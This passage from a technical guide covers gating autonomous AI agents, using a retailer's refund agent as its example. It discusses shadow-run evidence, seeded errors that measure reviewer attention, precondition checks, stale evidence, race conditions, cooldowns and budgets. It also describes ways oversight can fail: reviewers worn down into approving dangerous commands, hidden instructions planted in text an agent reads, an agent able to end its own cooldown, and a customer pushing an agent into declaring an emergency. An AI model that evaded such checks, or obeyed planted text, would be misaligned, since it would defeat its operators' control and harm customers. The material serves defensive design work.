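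| Simulated budget violations | 0 | No recommendation may exceed the shared budget |
| Changes of recommendation | At least 5 | Provides a sample for judging stability |
| Churn | Below 10% | Software that keeps reversing itself is unstable |

A shadow run counts as evidence only if it finishes without failing and reaches a decision, which can be a correct decision to leave a healthy budget unchanged. Runs that find nothing to decide don't count. Several runs in the same hour count as one, so the software can accumulate at most 24 hours of evidence a day.

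According to an earlier version of the nOps documentation, the hourly rule existed because the software could run every five minutes and so could have collected 50 runs in just over four hours. Under that version, customers could also reduce the requirements, but never below 1 day and 24 qualifying hours, which prevented same-day promotion. The current version lists the defaults but not these minimums.

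After each change, nOps reads the employee's limit back from the provider. If it can't confirm the new value, it records a failure, and the software returns to observing and has to pass the scorecard again. Like the gate's verification step, this check doesn't catch a poor decision that the software carried out correctly. According to the earlier documentation, the scorecard determines whether the software is promoted, not whether it keeps operating.

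By the arithmetic above, the minimum evidence rules out only high violation rates. After 50 clean hours, violations could still occur in up to about 6% of hours, or more than one a day. At the old floor of 24 hours, the exact formula gives 12%, or nearly three a day. Counting distinct hours removes repeated runs, but neighbouring hours still resemble each other. With a within-day correlation of 0.1, the 24 hours count as only about seven independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about a third of hours.

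The smaller samples are even weaker evidence. If churn means the share of changes that the software later reverses, five changes without a reversal are compatible with a true rate of up to 45%. A single settled forecast gives no information about how much the error varies.

These requirements are still defensible for nOps because a mistake does little lasting harm. A wrong limit may block an employee for a while, but an administrator can raise it again. nOps also states that the feature never raises a limit beyond the shared budget. Automating refunds would require much more evidence.

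Agents in MangoApps' workplace app leave probation after 50 successful actions with a 95% success rate, according to its *AI Operations FAQ*. An agent with 50 successes in 52 attempts would pass, although its true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

For Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft sets only a period, the two to four weeks mentioned earlier. At the retailer's volume and with a design effect of 6.9, two clean weeks give a bound of 2.5% and four give 1.2%, so only the four-week bound is below the break-even rate. But an agent that handles one incident every two days would have only 14 cases after four clean weeks, which gives a bound of 19%. Guidance that sets a period therefore also needs to set a minimum number of cases.

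### When reviewers stop checking

Microsoft also recommends switching to autonomy for the kinds of action that users consistently approve. Approvals are weaker evidence than a shadow run, where clerks decide without seeing the agent's proposal. Weber and Taneja (2026) point out in *The Digital Apprentice* that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully.

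Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of a coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to run commands but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive, since most of the commands are probably safe.

Anthropic also reports an experiment that tested attention directly. It replaced a single permission request in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

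Anthropic published these results to support replacing most permission requests with its automated check. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a clerk who handles real money. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The exact catch rate probably won't apply to refunds, but it fell over a session, and the same could happen to a clerk who approves 60 refunds a day.

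Checking fewer actions isn't always careless. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching for problems.

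Reviewers may also get worse over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of automation weakens the skills and attention that supervision requires. A clerk who has spent a year only approving refunds may no longer know the returns terms well enough to spot a wrong refund. Google DeepMind also anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers into approving whatever they see, in work cited by *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

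The retailer can measure attention with seeded cases, which are deliberately wrong proposals that the gate stops after approval. Hsu and colleagues suggest using them, and Weber and Taneja also recommend periodic seeded checks. For refunds, a seeded case might be a charge the retailer has already refunded, two genuine orders for the same amount, or a parcel returned one day late.

The vendor has to leave seeded cases out of the agent's error rate. Staff should know that some cases are seeded, but not which ones. One or two a day is enough, because with more, reviewers would come to expect errors and look harder than usual. Some should come late in the shift, after the clerk has approved 50 refunds.

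Suppose clerks catch 12 of 20 seeded errors, or 60%, and reject six of 840 real proposals as wrong. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the agent made about 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 errors, a rate of 1.2%. If they caught only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, the estimate would be 44 errors, or 5.3%. With 20 seeded cases, the true catch rate could be from about 36% to 81%, so the agent's error rate could be between 0.9% and 2.0%. That range includes the 1.6% break-even point, so the retailer would need more seeded cases before deciding.

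The catch rate also changes the bound for a log in which reviewers found nothing:

upper bound ≈ 3 × design effect ÷ (n × catch rate)

For 840 decisions, a design effect of 6.9 and a catch rate of 60%, the bound is 4.1%, compared with 0.36% from the simple formula. Reviewers of the shadow log can miss errors too, so the vendor should also mix seeded cases into the samples they review.

These calculations assume that seeded errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. They had run generic checks unsuited to finding those defects. If the vendor seeds only obvious errors, the catch rate will be too high and the agent will look safer than it is. Better cases to seed are wrong refunds that clerks approved and the accounts team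 found a month later.

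## Preconditions and the age of evidence

A shadow run estimates how often the agent is wrong across many refunds, but it doesn't show whether the next $64 refund is right, because a clerk may have paid it five minutes ago. The gate detects this by checking the refund's preconditions just before it pays.

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed research on agents that operate networks and cloud services. They list outdated evidence among the failures these agents introduce, and propose that each level of autonomy have its own required evidence and its own checks the agent can't bypass. The research is fairly strong on agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete on agents that change live systems.

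### What to check

The table lists six preconditions worth enforcing. The examples are for the billing agent and for an agent that restarts failing web services.

| Precondition | $64 refund | Restart of a web service |
|---|---|---|
| The target is still in the expected state | The payment service shows two settled charges and no refund | The service is still failing, and nobody has just installed a new version |
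| There is enough independent evidence | The payment service shows two charges, but the order system shows one order | Test requests from outside fail too, as the service's own error count suggests |
| The evidence is recent enough | The charges are younger than the maximum age for this fact | The error count covers the last minute |
| No human is working on the case | No clerk has the ticket open | No engineer has taken on the incident |
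| There is a way to undo the action | None exists, so the $100 limit has to contain the loss | A standby copy can take over if the service doesn't come back |
| Any approval the tier requires is valid | A clerk approved exactly this refund, and the approval hasn't expired | An engineer approved this restart of this service |

Two sources are independent only if no single fault could make both wrong. If the order system copies its list of charges from the payment service, finding the same two charges in both systems is still only one piece of evidence. The number of orders is separate evidence, and it distinguishes a double charge from a customer who bought the same thing twice.

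The check for human work depends on clerks leaving a record. If a clerk settles a complaint by phone without opening the ticket, the gate cannot detect it. The help desk could mark a case as taken whenever a clerk looks up the order.

### Why code has to do the checking

Telling the agent to look again before it acts would be simpler but unreliable, because models often don't do it. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) had three recent models answer questions from a set of files, and changed a file just after the model had read it. Without a warning, the models answered 15 to 24 of 40 questions correctly. A notice that the file had changed raised this to 23 to 31. All three models answered all 40 correctly when software outside the model corrected the old text or forced the model to read the file again.

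The detailed records for one model, GLM 5.2, show why the notice wasn't enough. The model was right in 17 of 18 cases when it read the file again after a notice, but in only 6 of 22 when it didn't. The test covered only local files and answers to questions, so the exact rates may not apply to refunds.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that operate a web browser. In one test, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs at most $600, but the price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is planning. All ten agents failed the tests in which a price or stock level changed. For one agent, a warning in the prompt made no measurable difference, but code that checked for changes just before each action prevented the fault in all 14 test cases.

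Models are also poor judges of elapsed time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models' decisions about when to look something up again with people's judgements of when an assistant should do so. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, no model scored above 65%, even with a timestamp on every message. A general reminder about elapsed time had little effect, although detailed rules with examples helped some of the reasoning models. The models looked things up more often as conversations grew longer, possibly because they were responding to the number of messages rather than the time elapsed. The gate should therefore take the time from a trusted clock, in line with *ChronoState* (2026), which treats elapsed time as information supplied by the surrounding system.

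Newer models handle some timing tasks better, but not reliably. In *Words to World* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent running Opus 5 met every timing requirement in 10 of 15 tasks. Those tasks test whether an agent can schedule and coordinate actions, which is a different skill from noticing that a fact is out of date.

The wording of a request can also lead a system to rely on an outdated fact. *STALE* (2026) describes a memory system that correctly answered that a user had moved from Seattle to Austin, but became unreliable when a question assumed the user still lived in Seattle. A customer who writes "nobody has refunded me" an hour after a clerk issued the refund makes the same kind of assumption.

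The checking code must treat a missing value as a failure. Suppose the gate refuses a refund if the number of earlier refunds is greater than zero. If the payment service times out and the number is empty, some programming languages evaluate "empty is greater than zero" as false, and the gate approves the refund. The rule should instead allow a refund only if the payment service reports exactly zero earlier refunds. Podala Narasimha's sample policy for Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many computers, rejects an agent's change if Kubernetes can't evaluate the rule. Kubernetes' *Tool Authorization in Agentic Networking*, a provisional design that isn't ready for production, likewise denies any tool call that no rule allows.

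### Measuring age from the source

Evidence starts to age when a system or person observes the fact at its source. Suppose one of the 400 organisations exports its charges at 02:00, its help desk copies the export at 09:00, and the agent reads the copy at 14:30. If the gate acts at 14:32, the evidence is 12 hours and 32 minutes old, although the agent read it only two minutes earlier. Each copy must therefore include the original observation time. If it doesn't, the age is unknown and the precondition fails.

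Software often stores only the time a record last changed, not the time it was last confirmed. A charge that last changed ten days ago may still be fresh evidence if the payment service confirmed it a second ago.

A conclusion is as old as the oldest fact it depends on. Liu and colleagues' software corrects outdated tool results, but not the summaries and plans the model has already made from them. If the billing agent summarised a complaint this morning, the gate should check the charges directly instead of relying on that summary.

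### Calculating a maximum age

Suppose a fact changes at an average rate λ, and a change is equally likely at any moment, whatever happened before. If we divide a period t into n short intervals, the chance of no change in any one interval is about 1 − λt/n. The chance of no change in the whole period is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λt) as the intervals get shorter. So:

chance that the fact is out of date = 1 − e^(−λt)

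If the operator accepts a chance ε that the fact is out of date, the limit is:

maximum age = −ln(1 − ε) ÷ λ

For small ε, this is close to ε ÷ λ. If the retailer's orders change every 48 hours on average and the retailer accepts a 1% chance, the limit is 0.01005 × 48 = 0.48 hours, or about 29 minutes. The rates in the other rows below are also illustrative.

| Fact | Average time between changes | Maximum age at 1% | Maximum age at 0.1% |
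|---|---|---|---|
| Returns terms | 90 days | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| State of an order | 48 hours | 29 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Who is handling the ticket | 2 hours | 72 seconds | 7 seconds |

If a refund depends on all three facts, their rates add up, and the limit for a 1% chance that any of them is out of date falls to 69 seconds, a figure determined largely by the fastest-changing fact.

The retailer can estimate the rate from its own records. If 1,000 open orders change 3,500 times in a week, each order changes on average once every 1,000 × 168 ÷ 3,500 = 48 hours. The count should exclude closed orders, which rarely change and would make the limit too generous. The retailer can also count only changes that would affect the decision. If these are one in ten, the average time between them is 480 hours and the limit is 4.8 hours.

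The formula fails when changes cluster around the event that triggered the agent. A complaint about a double charge reaches the clerks as well as the agent. If clerks settle 30% of such complaints within half an hour, evidence from the moment of the complaint is out of date about 30% of the time after 29 minutes, rather than the 1% given by the formula. Similarly, an alarm about a failing web service brings in engineers, so the service changes fastest just when the agent is about to restart it. In such cases, the retailer should use past complaints to measure what share of the orders had changed after one minute, five minutes and so on, and set the limit where that share reaches 1%.

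The formula also fails for scheduled changes. Evidence from 01:59 may be useless at 02:01 if new charges load at 02:00. An attacker who controls a web page can change it at the worst moment, so no average rate applies.

For most refunds, the gate can avoid the problem by reading the charges again, which takes a fraction of a second. The limit matters more where the gate can't query the source directly. At the organisation with the nightly export, a limit of 29 minutes would rule out autonomous refunds for almost the whole day. That organisation needs a live connection to its payment service, or a clerk who checks that service before approving.

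### Two workers refund the same order

A fact can still change between the gate's check and the action. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 tasks for agents in areas such as banking and travel. In 56 of them, a later step relied on information the agent had read earlier and could go wrong if that information changed in between. The study counted tasks where the fault could occur, not actual failures. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found only two studies of the fault in the literature it reviewed, one on agents in general and one on browser agents.

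Suppose a customer reports two $64 charges for one order, once by email and once by chat. Two workers, which are parallel copies of the gate program, each handle one message.

| Time | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32:06.0 | Reads two charges, no refund | |
| 14:32:06.1 | | Reads two charges, no refund |
| 14:32:06.3 | Refunds the first charge | |
| 14:32:06.4 | | Refunds the second charge |

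Both workers read the facts correctly, but the customer gets $128 back and keeps the goods. A payment service that refuses to refund more than the original charge wouldn't prevent this, because the workers chose different charges.

Shortening the gap doesn't solve the problem. Lilienthal and Hong combined pairs of tool calls into single tools, which cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Jiang and colleagues reduced it from about 10 seconds of planning to 0.13 seconds. But an order that changes at random, on average once every 48 hours, already has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing within 10 seconds. The two workers collided because the same customer had triggered both, and they could collide again within a tenth of a second.

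Version numbers work however short the gap is. The order record has a number that rises with every change, and both workers read version 7. Each then makes a conditional write, which marks the order as "refund in progress" only if it is still at version 7. Worker A succeeds and the record moves to version 8, so worker B's write fails and B sends no refund. The database must compare the version and write the change in one indivisible step. Otherwise, both workers could pass the version check before either write changes the record.

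In *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared record without such a check and overwrote each other's work unnoticed in all 20 trials. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) uses version numbers for agents that edit the same files. An agent whose write fails receives the current content, a list of what changed, and a short reservation that stops two agents from repeatedly invalidating each other's work.

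It would be better still for the system that performs the action to also check the precondition. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept an action together with a condition, and carry it out only if the condition still holds. Kubernetes' *KEP-5681* proposes permissions that depend on the data inside an object, not just its name and type. If a payment service has no conditional refund, the vendor has to check its own order record instead, and a clerk who issues a refund through the payment service's website bypasses that record.

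Another remedy is for worker A to lock the order for 30 seconds while worker B waits. The lock has to expire so that the order doesn't stay blocked if worker A crashes. But if worker A only stalls for 40 seconds, worker B can take over the lock and pay, and then worker A resumes and pays as well. Numbering the locks prevents this if the payment service rejects requests with an older number, but many services can't do that.

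*CoAgent* (2026) argues that the standard forms of locking and version checking are inadequate for agents, partly because some actions take effect only in the outside world. A database can discard changes when it detects a conflict, but it can't reverse a refund. The gate therefore has to resolve any conflict before it calls the payment service.

An idempotency key is a label on the payment request. If the payment service receives the same key again, it returns the first result instead of paying twice. Both workers must produce the same key, so they should build it from the retailer, the order and the reason, such as "order 5531, double charge". A random key for each attempt would let both refunds through. The key also makes it safe to retry when the connection fails before the gate receives confirmation of the refund. The protection lasts only as long as the payment service stores the key.

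Finally, the gate reads the result back, as nOps does after changing a spending limit. If it finds refunds of $128 for an overcharge of $64, it can alert a clerk the same minute, but it can't recover the money. Jiang and colleagues also consider having a language model judge whether an action had the intended effect, but note that this is slow and the judgements can vary between runs. For refunds, code can compare the amounts instead.

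### Approvals that expire

Approvals also go out of date, and they can be applied to the wrong action. In his 2026 design for agents on Kubernetes, Podala Narasimha ties each approval to one exact call. The gate holds the call while a person reviews the requester, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. It then stores the approval with a hash, a short code calculated from the tool's name and arguments. If a clerk approves a $64 refund and the agent submits $640, the hash no longer matches and the gate refuses the call. The approval also expires after a set time. The design is an independent researcher's proposal, not an official Kubernetes feature, and the paper reports no measurements.

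The hash should also cover the organisation's identifier, because two of the 400 organisations may each have an order 5531. The gate should mark each approval as used, since the hash alone wouldn't stop an identical second refund before the approval expires.

A matching hash shows only that the call hasn't changed, so the gate still has to check the other preconditions after approval. Because of those checks, an approval can reasonably last longer than 29 minutes. Its expiry guards against changes that only the clerk would know about, such as a promise made to the customer on the phone. The end of the clerk's shift would be a sensible limit.

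### Sentry's conditions for automatic fixes

Sentry sells software that records errors in other programs. Sentry's *Autofix* describes an agent that looks for the cause of an error and can open a pull request, a proposed code change that others review before it goes into the program. With automation enabled, the agent starts by itself if the error has at least 10 recorded events, has occurred within the last 14 days and has a sufficient fixability score, which is a model's estimate of how easy the error is to fix.

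The minimum of 10 events keeps the agent from working on one-off errors. Mindru, a Sentry customer, describes an error with enough recorded events as "clearly not a fluke" in *From 57 bugs to 1, thanks to Seer*, a guest post on Sentry's blog. But ten events may not be independent, since one user could have reloaded a broken page ten times.

The 14-day limit keeps the agent from spending effort on errors that have stopped. It would be far too long for a refund, but here an outdated error leads at worst to a pull request that a reviewer can close. The fixability score screens out errors that the agent would probably fail to fix, but it is a prediction and can't replace a check of the facts.

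The customer also chooses whether the agent stops after finding the cause, after planning the fix or after drafting a pull request. The agent stops there even if the model gives the error a very high fixability score. None of the three starting conditions checks whether an engineer is already working on the error.

Mindru receives pull requests every few days and usually finds them sound. One alarmed him because a colleague had connected a second coding agent to Sentry a few days earlier, and he saw no link back to Sentry. He approved the change from his phone, against his better judgement. The conditions had worked as intended, but he didn't know why the agent had acted.

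### What strict checks cost

Every precondition also blocks some actions that would have been right. For example, Jiang and colleagues' safeguard can stop an agent because an advertisement on the page has changed. If five checks each independently block 2% of good refunds, about 10% of good refunds go to a clerk (1 − 0.98⁵). With about 50 good refunds a day, that is about five.

By the earlier break-even calculation, a check pays for itself if more than about 1.6% of the refunds it refuses would have been wrong. Reviewers have to judge the refused cases to find this share, because the number of refusals alone doesn't show whether a check is too strict. The table gives an illustrative result for 30 days and 1,800 proposals.

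| Reason for refusal | Refusals | Would have been wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second charge was only a temporary hold | 270 | 270 | Keep the check and correct the agent |
| The evidence was too old | 30 | 0 | Read the source again before refusing |
| A clerk was already on the case | 20 | 8 | Keep the check |
| The payment service didn't answer | 15, all on one day | 0 | Retry later and investigate the cause |
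| The customer already had a refund | 0 | – | Test whether the check works |

None of those 30 refunds would have been wrong, but 30 cases are too few to justify relaxing the age limit. By the 3/n rule, they are compatible with a true share of wrong refunds of up to 10%, well above 1.6%. Reading the source again avoids most of these refusals without accepting older evidence.

A check that never refuses anything may be unnecessary or broken. The vendor can test a duplicate-refund check, for example, by proposing a second refund on a test order that already has one. A check may also appear never to refuse anything because the gate stops at an earlier failure, so the gate should run every check and log the results.

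The vendor should find out why refusals have suddenly risen before anyone relaxes a rule. The cause may be an outage, but Podala Narasimha also treats a spike in denied calls as a strong sign that someone has hidden instructions in text the agent reads. The vendor should also check each organisation's refusals separately. If clerks at one organisation leave tickets assigned to themselves when they go home, the gate will refuse nearly every refund there overnight, but the average refusal rate across 400 organisations will barely change.

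If the retailer still wants a looser limit, it should change one limit at a time and test each change first. Raising the maximum age from 29 to 60 minutes increases the chance that an order is out of date from 1% to about 2.1%. The gate can keep enforcing the old limit while it logs the refunds that the new one would have allowed. If reviewers find no wrong refunds among 188 such cases, and the cases are independent, the share of these refunds that are wrong is probably below 1.6% and the retailer can adopt the new limit.

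## Cooldowns between actions

A cooldown makes the agent wait after an action until its readings can reflect what it has done. Rereading the facts just before the next action doesn't help if the effect of the previous one hasn't appeared yet. For example, a load reading taken a second ago may still show an overloaded service, although the agent has already ordered enough servers to fix it.

Suppose the retailer also uses an agent that adds servers to its online shop. The shop runs on 100 servers at 84% load. Every 5 minutes the agent checks the load and adds 20% capacity if the load is above 80%. New servers take 20 minutes to start, load their data and take over a share of the traffic.

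| Minute | Load the agent reads | Servers running or ordered after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 120 |
| 5 | 84% | 144 |
| 10 | 84% | 173 |
| 15 | 84% | 207 |
| 20 | 70% | 207 |

The agent reaches 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07 times the original capacity, although the first step alone lowers the load to 70%. The other 87 servers keep arriving until minute 35, when the load is about 41%.

### How long to wait

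The cooldown has to cover two periods:

wait ≥ time for the effect to appear + time needed to measure it

The second period matters because few agents act on a single reading. If this agent used the average load over the last 5 minutes, the average at minute 20 would still consist of old readings, so the agent would add a fifth step and reach 2.49 times the original capacity.

The retailer can estimate both periods from its logs. For the first, it can measure the time from each past request for an addition until the load fell by at least half the expected amount and stayed at least that low. It should leave out additions during which traffic changed sharply, because the load would have changed anyway.

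The time needed for measurement depends on how much the readings vary. Suppose one-minute readings have a standard deviation σ of 7 points, and the step should lower the load by Δ = 14 points, from 84% to 70%. The average of n readings has a standard deviation of 7/√n. To tell whether the step worked, the midpoint of 77% should lie two of these standard deviations from both 84% and 70%, which gives:

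n = (4σ ÷ Δ)² = (4 × 7 ÷ 14)² = 4

Four minutes of readings would then mislead the agent about 2% of the time. This assumes the readings are independent, but readings a minute apart usually resemble each other, so the retailer should allow somewhat longer. An effect half as large needs four times as many readings, so an agent that takes smaller steps has to wait longer after each one.

The cooldown in this example is 20 + 4 = 24 minutes. In practice the delay varies. Suppose that of 100 past additions, half took effect within 12 minutes and 95 within 20, but the slowest took 55. A cooldown based on the median would end too early half the time, while one based on the slowest case would delay second steps that the shop needs. The gate can instead keep the cooldown running until it detects the effect, and alert a person if the load hasn't changed after 24 minutes. That person should find out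 whether the servers are just slow or failed to start before the agent orders more.

Refunds also have a feedback delay, because a card refund can take several days to reach the customer's statement, and she may write again in the meantime. The payment service records the refund at once, so the precondition stops a second refund of the same charge. The cooldown guards against the agent refunding a different charge to settle the repeated complaint. The 24-hour wait in the earlier shadow example is too short, but five days would cover most cases. If 2 of the 60 proposals a day concern customers refunded within the past five days, the longer wait costs about $2 a day in clerks' time.

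### What the cooldown applies to

Each cooldown also needs a key, the thing it applies to. The table shows the choices for a refund.

| Key | What the agent can't do during the wait | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| One charge | Refund this charge again | Refund the same customer's other charges |
| One customer | Refund this customer again | Refund a second account in the same household |
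| All refunds | Refund anyone | Send replies and tag tickets |
| The whole retailer | Take any action | Nothing |

If the cooldown key is too narrow, the agent can alternate between related targets. Suppose an agent that restarts web services has a 20-minute cooldown for each service. The checkout page is slow, so the agent restarts the checkout service. Ten minutes later, while that cooldown is still running, it restarts the payment database instead, which cuts off the checkout service's connections. Ten minutes after that, it restarts the checkout service again. Customers experience a restart every 10 minutes even though the agent follows the 20-minute cooldown for each service. One cooldown should therefore cover all the services that depend on each other.

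A key that is too wide blocks urgent work. If a 24-hour cooldown applied to all refunds, the retailer's agent could issue one a day instead of 60. Wide keys make sense where one failure can cause the next. Redis, which sells database software, applies a default cooldown of one hour to a whole cluster of servers. If a second server fails within the hour, some data has no backup copy until the wait ends. Redis accepts this because the heavy use that brought down the first servers could also bring down the server that receives the new copies. The cluster could then lose the majority it needs to keep running.

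The gate can also combine keys and allow an action only when every applicable cooldown has ended. Rackspace's *Auto Scale Cooldowns Work*, for example, describes one cooldown for a group of servers and others for individual scaling policies.

### Three established designs

Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling adds and removes rented servers. According to AWS's *Scaling cooldowns for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling*, its cooldown starts when the last server has finished launching or shutting down, so launch time doesn't count towards the wait. The default of 300 seconds can still be too short. If launching took 5 of the 20 minutes in the retailer's example, the cooldown would end at minute 10 and the agent would act a second time before it saw any effect from the first action.

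AWS now advises against these cooldowns and the simple scaling policies that use them. It prefers target tracking, which adjusts the number of servers to keep a measure such as load near a chosen value. AWS's *Set the default instance warmup for an Auto Scaling group* explains that new servers count toward the group's capacity while they warm up. The group can therefore respond to a further rise in demand without adding servers twice for the same demand.

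The Kubernetes autoscaler, which changes how many copies of a program are running, also counts capacity that isn't ready yet. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives its formula:

desired copies = current copies × measured load ÷ target load, rounded up

With 10 copies at 84% processor load and a target of 70%, the autoscaler calculates that it needs 12 copies. At the next check, 15 seconds later by default, the two new copies are still starting, and the autoscaler counts their load as zero. The average is (10 × 84 + 2 × 0) ÷ 12 = 70%, so it adds no more copies.

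Before removing copies, the autoscaler applies a stabilisation window, using the highest result from the last 5 minutes. If the results were 12, 9, 11 and 8, it keeps 12 copies. A cooldown runs from the last action, whereas this wait restarts with each new peak. There is no window for adding copies. AWS suggests the reverse, a shorter cooldown for removing servers, because removal finishes sooner. The Kubernetes default seems to be chosen because too few copies usually hurt users more than too many. Even 5 minutes may be too short. GitLab's *Set stabilizationWindowSeconds for HPA* considered a longer window after server errors appeared around scaling events.

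Orchestrator manages clusters of MySQL databases. If a cluster's main server fails, it promotes one of the copies to replace it, which is called a failover. After an automatic failover starts, Orchestrator blocks another on the same cluster for a period the operator sets, according to *“MySQL High Availability tools” followup, the missing piece* (2017), a blog post by one of its developers. GitHub used one hour. ProxySQL took over the tool's maintenance in 2026 (Cannao, *Announcing the future of Orchestrator*, 2026), and its minimal configuration for PostgreSQL databases sets the block to 10 seconds (Cannao, *Orchestrator for PostgreSQL*, 2026).

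The block is timed from the start of a failover, so it can end before the failover does. *Multiple recoveries running in parallel?* (Lintes, 2020) describes a network fault that made a cluster's servers unreachable for about five hours. The first recovery couldn't finish, and Orchestrator started another every hour. Two of the five recoveries failed. The other three finished at about the same time once the connection returned, and split the four-server cluster into two separate clusters of two. This is one user's account, and nobody replied with a diagnosis. A gate can prevent this by refusing a second action while the first is unfinished and starting the timer only when the first ends.

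| Design | What the wait applies to | Length | Who or what can bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC2 Auto Scaling | A group of servers | 300 seconds by default; a policy can set its own | Manual changes by default, scheduled changes, replacement of unhealthy servers |
| Kubernetes autoscaler | One program and one direction | 300 seconds for removing copies, none for adding | An administrator can change the window |
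| Orchestrator | A database cluster | Set by the operator; one hour at GitHub | A person or program that acknowledges the last failover; a person who forces a new one |

Some systems don't need a cooldown. VTOrc is the version of Orchestrator in Vitess, software for running MySQL on a large scale. Gupta and Sigireddi (2024) explain in *VTOrc* that its developers removed the cooldown, which was 30 seconds by default, because the tool locks the databases concerned and rereads their state before each repair. This works for failovers because the new main server is visible as soon as the failover is complete. At the retailer's shop, however, a fresh reading at minute 5 would still show 84%, even with a lock.

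### Undoing, restarting and retrying

If adding and removing servers have separate cooldowns, an agent can add some, remove them and add them again without breaking either rule. One cooldown should cover an action and its opposite. Humio's *Failover Timing Reference*, for log-analysis software, describes a stricter approach in which, after an automatic switch to a backup system, the procedure disables the route to the original so that traffic can't switch back by itself. The retailer could similarly require a person's approval before the agent repeats an action it has undone, since at least one of its decisions was probably wrong.

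Restarting the gate can erase timers held in memory. If the gate crashes every 5 minutes, a 24-minute cooldown never runs its full length, and the agent's own actions may be causing the crashes. According to its code documentation on pkg.go.dev, Orchestrator uses a database to store its recoveries, the attempts it blocked, and the earlier recovery that caused each block. The retailer's gate should store the time of each action with the organisation's records, and treat a timer it can't read as still running.

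The cooldown should let through retries of the same action, such as when the connection fails and the gate sends the $64 refund again with the same idempotency key. An attempt with a new key is a new action and has to wait. The gate should start the cooldown before it sends the request, because a refund that timed out may have gone through. If the payment service clearly rejected the request, the gate can remove the cooldown.

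### Overrides and emergencies

People sometimes have good reason to allow a second action early, for example because they know the first one failed. When someone acknowledges a failover in Orchestrator, the block ends, and the tool records who acknowledged it and any comment. A program can also send the acknowledgement, so an agent with that permission could end its own cooldown. The retailer's gate should therefore accept an override only from staff. A restart by an engineer should also start the agent's cooldown, because its effect takes as long to appear as that of a restart by the agent.

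A cooldown can do harm in an emergency by delaying an urgent action. In Little's *Orchestrator stuck trying to failover mariadb* (2021), an outage at Amazon took down a cluster's main database server. Orchestrator did not promote a copy because, according to its error message, the cluster had "recently experienced a failover". Little found no sign of an earlier attempt in the logs. A list of recoveries had a few entries but no steps, and the discussion ended without an explanation. The error message included the commands for lifting the block, but they only help if someone reads them in time. A gate should therefore alert a person as soon as a cooldown stops an urgent action.

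The retailer can compare the costs in advance. Suppose the shop loses $100 for every minute it is down, and one restart hasn't helped. Waiting out a 24-minute cooldown costs $2,400. An immediate second restart with a 10% chance of prolonging the outage by an hour has an expected cost of $600. Waiting for an engineer who responds within 5 minutes costs up to $500 in lost sales, if the engineer avoids the harmful restart and the shop then recovers at once. At night, when a response might take 15 minutes, the operator could reasonably allow one early restart. This exception should depend on a measured fact, such as the failure of all test requests from outside. If the agent could declare an emergency itself, a customer might persuade it to do so by repeatedly writing "urgent".

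### Cooldown, threshold gap or rate limit

A cooldown won't stop every oscillation. Suppose new servers now take effect within a minute, so feedback delay isn't the cause. The agent adds 20 servers when the load is above 80% and removes 20 when it is below 80%. With 100 servers the load is 82%, so the agent adds 20. With 120 the load is 68%, so the agent removes them again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely even though every reading is correct.

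| Remedy | Result over a day, with a check every 5 minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 288 changes |
| Cooldown of 25 minutes | About 58 changes |
| Rate limit of 10 changes a day | 10 changes in the first 45 minutes, then 100 servers at 82% load |
| Threshold gap: add above 80%, remove below 60% | 1 change, then 120 servers at 68% load |

The cooldown slows the oscillation but doesn't end it. The rate limit, which caps the number of actions in a period, ends it but leaves the shop overloaded for the rest of the day. The threshold gap, or hysteresis, removes the cause, provided the gap is wider than the effect of a single action. Adding 20% more capacity lowers a load of 80% to 67%, so the lower threshold must be below 67%.

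The threshold gap would not have been enough in the first example. The four steps cut the load to 41%, well below 60%, so the agent would have started removing servers it had just added. The delay caused this problem, and only a cooldown or a count of the servers already on order would have prevented it.

Kubernetes has separate settings for these remedies. Besides the stabilisation window, the autoscaler ignores deviations of up to 10% from the target by default, and an administrator can limit how many copies it adds or removes per minute. Some delays resemble cooldowns but work as rate limits. For GitHub's Agentic Workflows, *Rate Limiting Controls* specifies a fixed 10-second wait between assignments of work to agents, to spread the load. The next assignment then goes ahead whether or not the previous one has had any effect.

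## Budgets and automatic stops

A five-day cooldown keeps the agent from refunding the same customer twice, but the agent can still wrongly refund 60 different customers in a day. An action budget caps the daily total whatever the reason for each refund, so the operator doesn't have to predict what kind of mistake the agent will make.

### What to cap

A budget can cap the number of actions, the money they move, the share of records or machines they touch, or the cost of running the agent.

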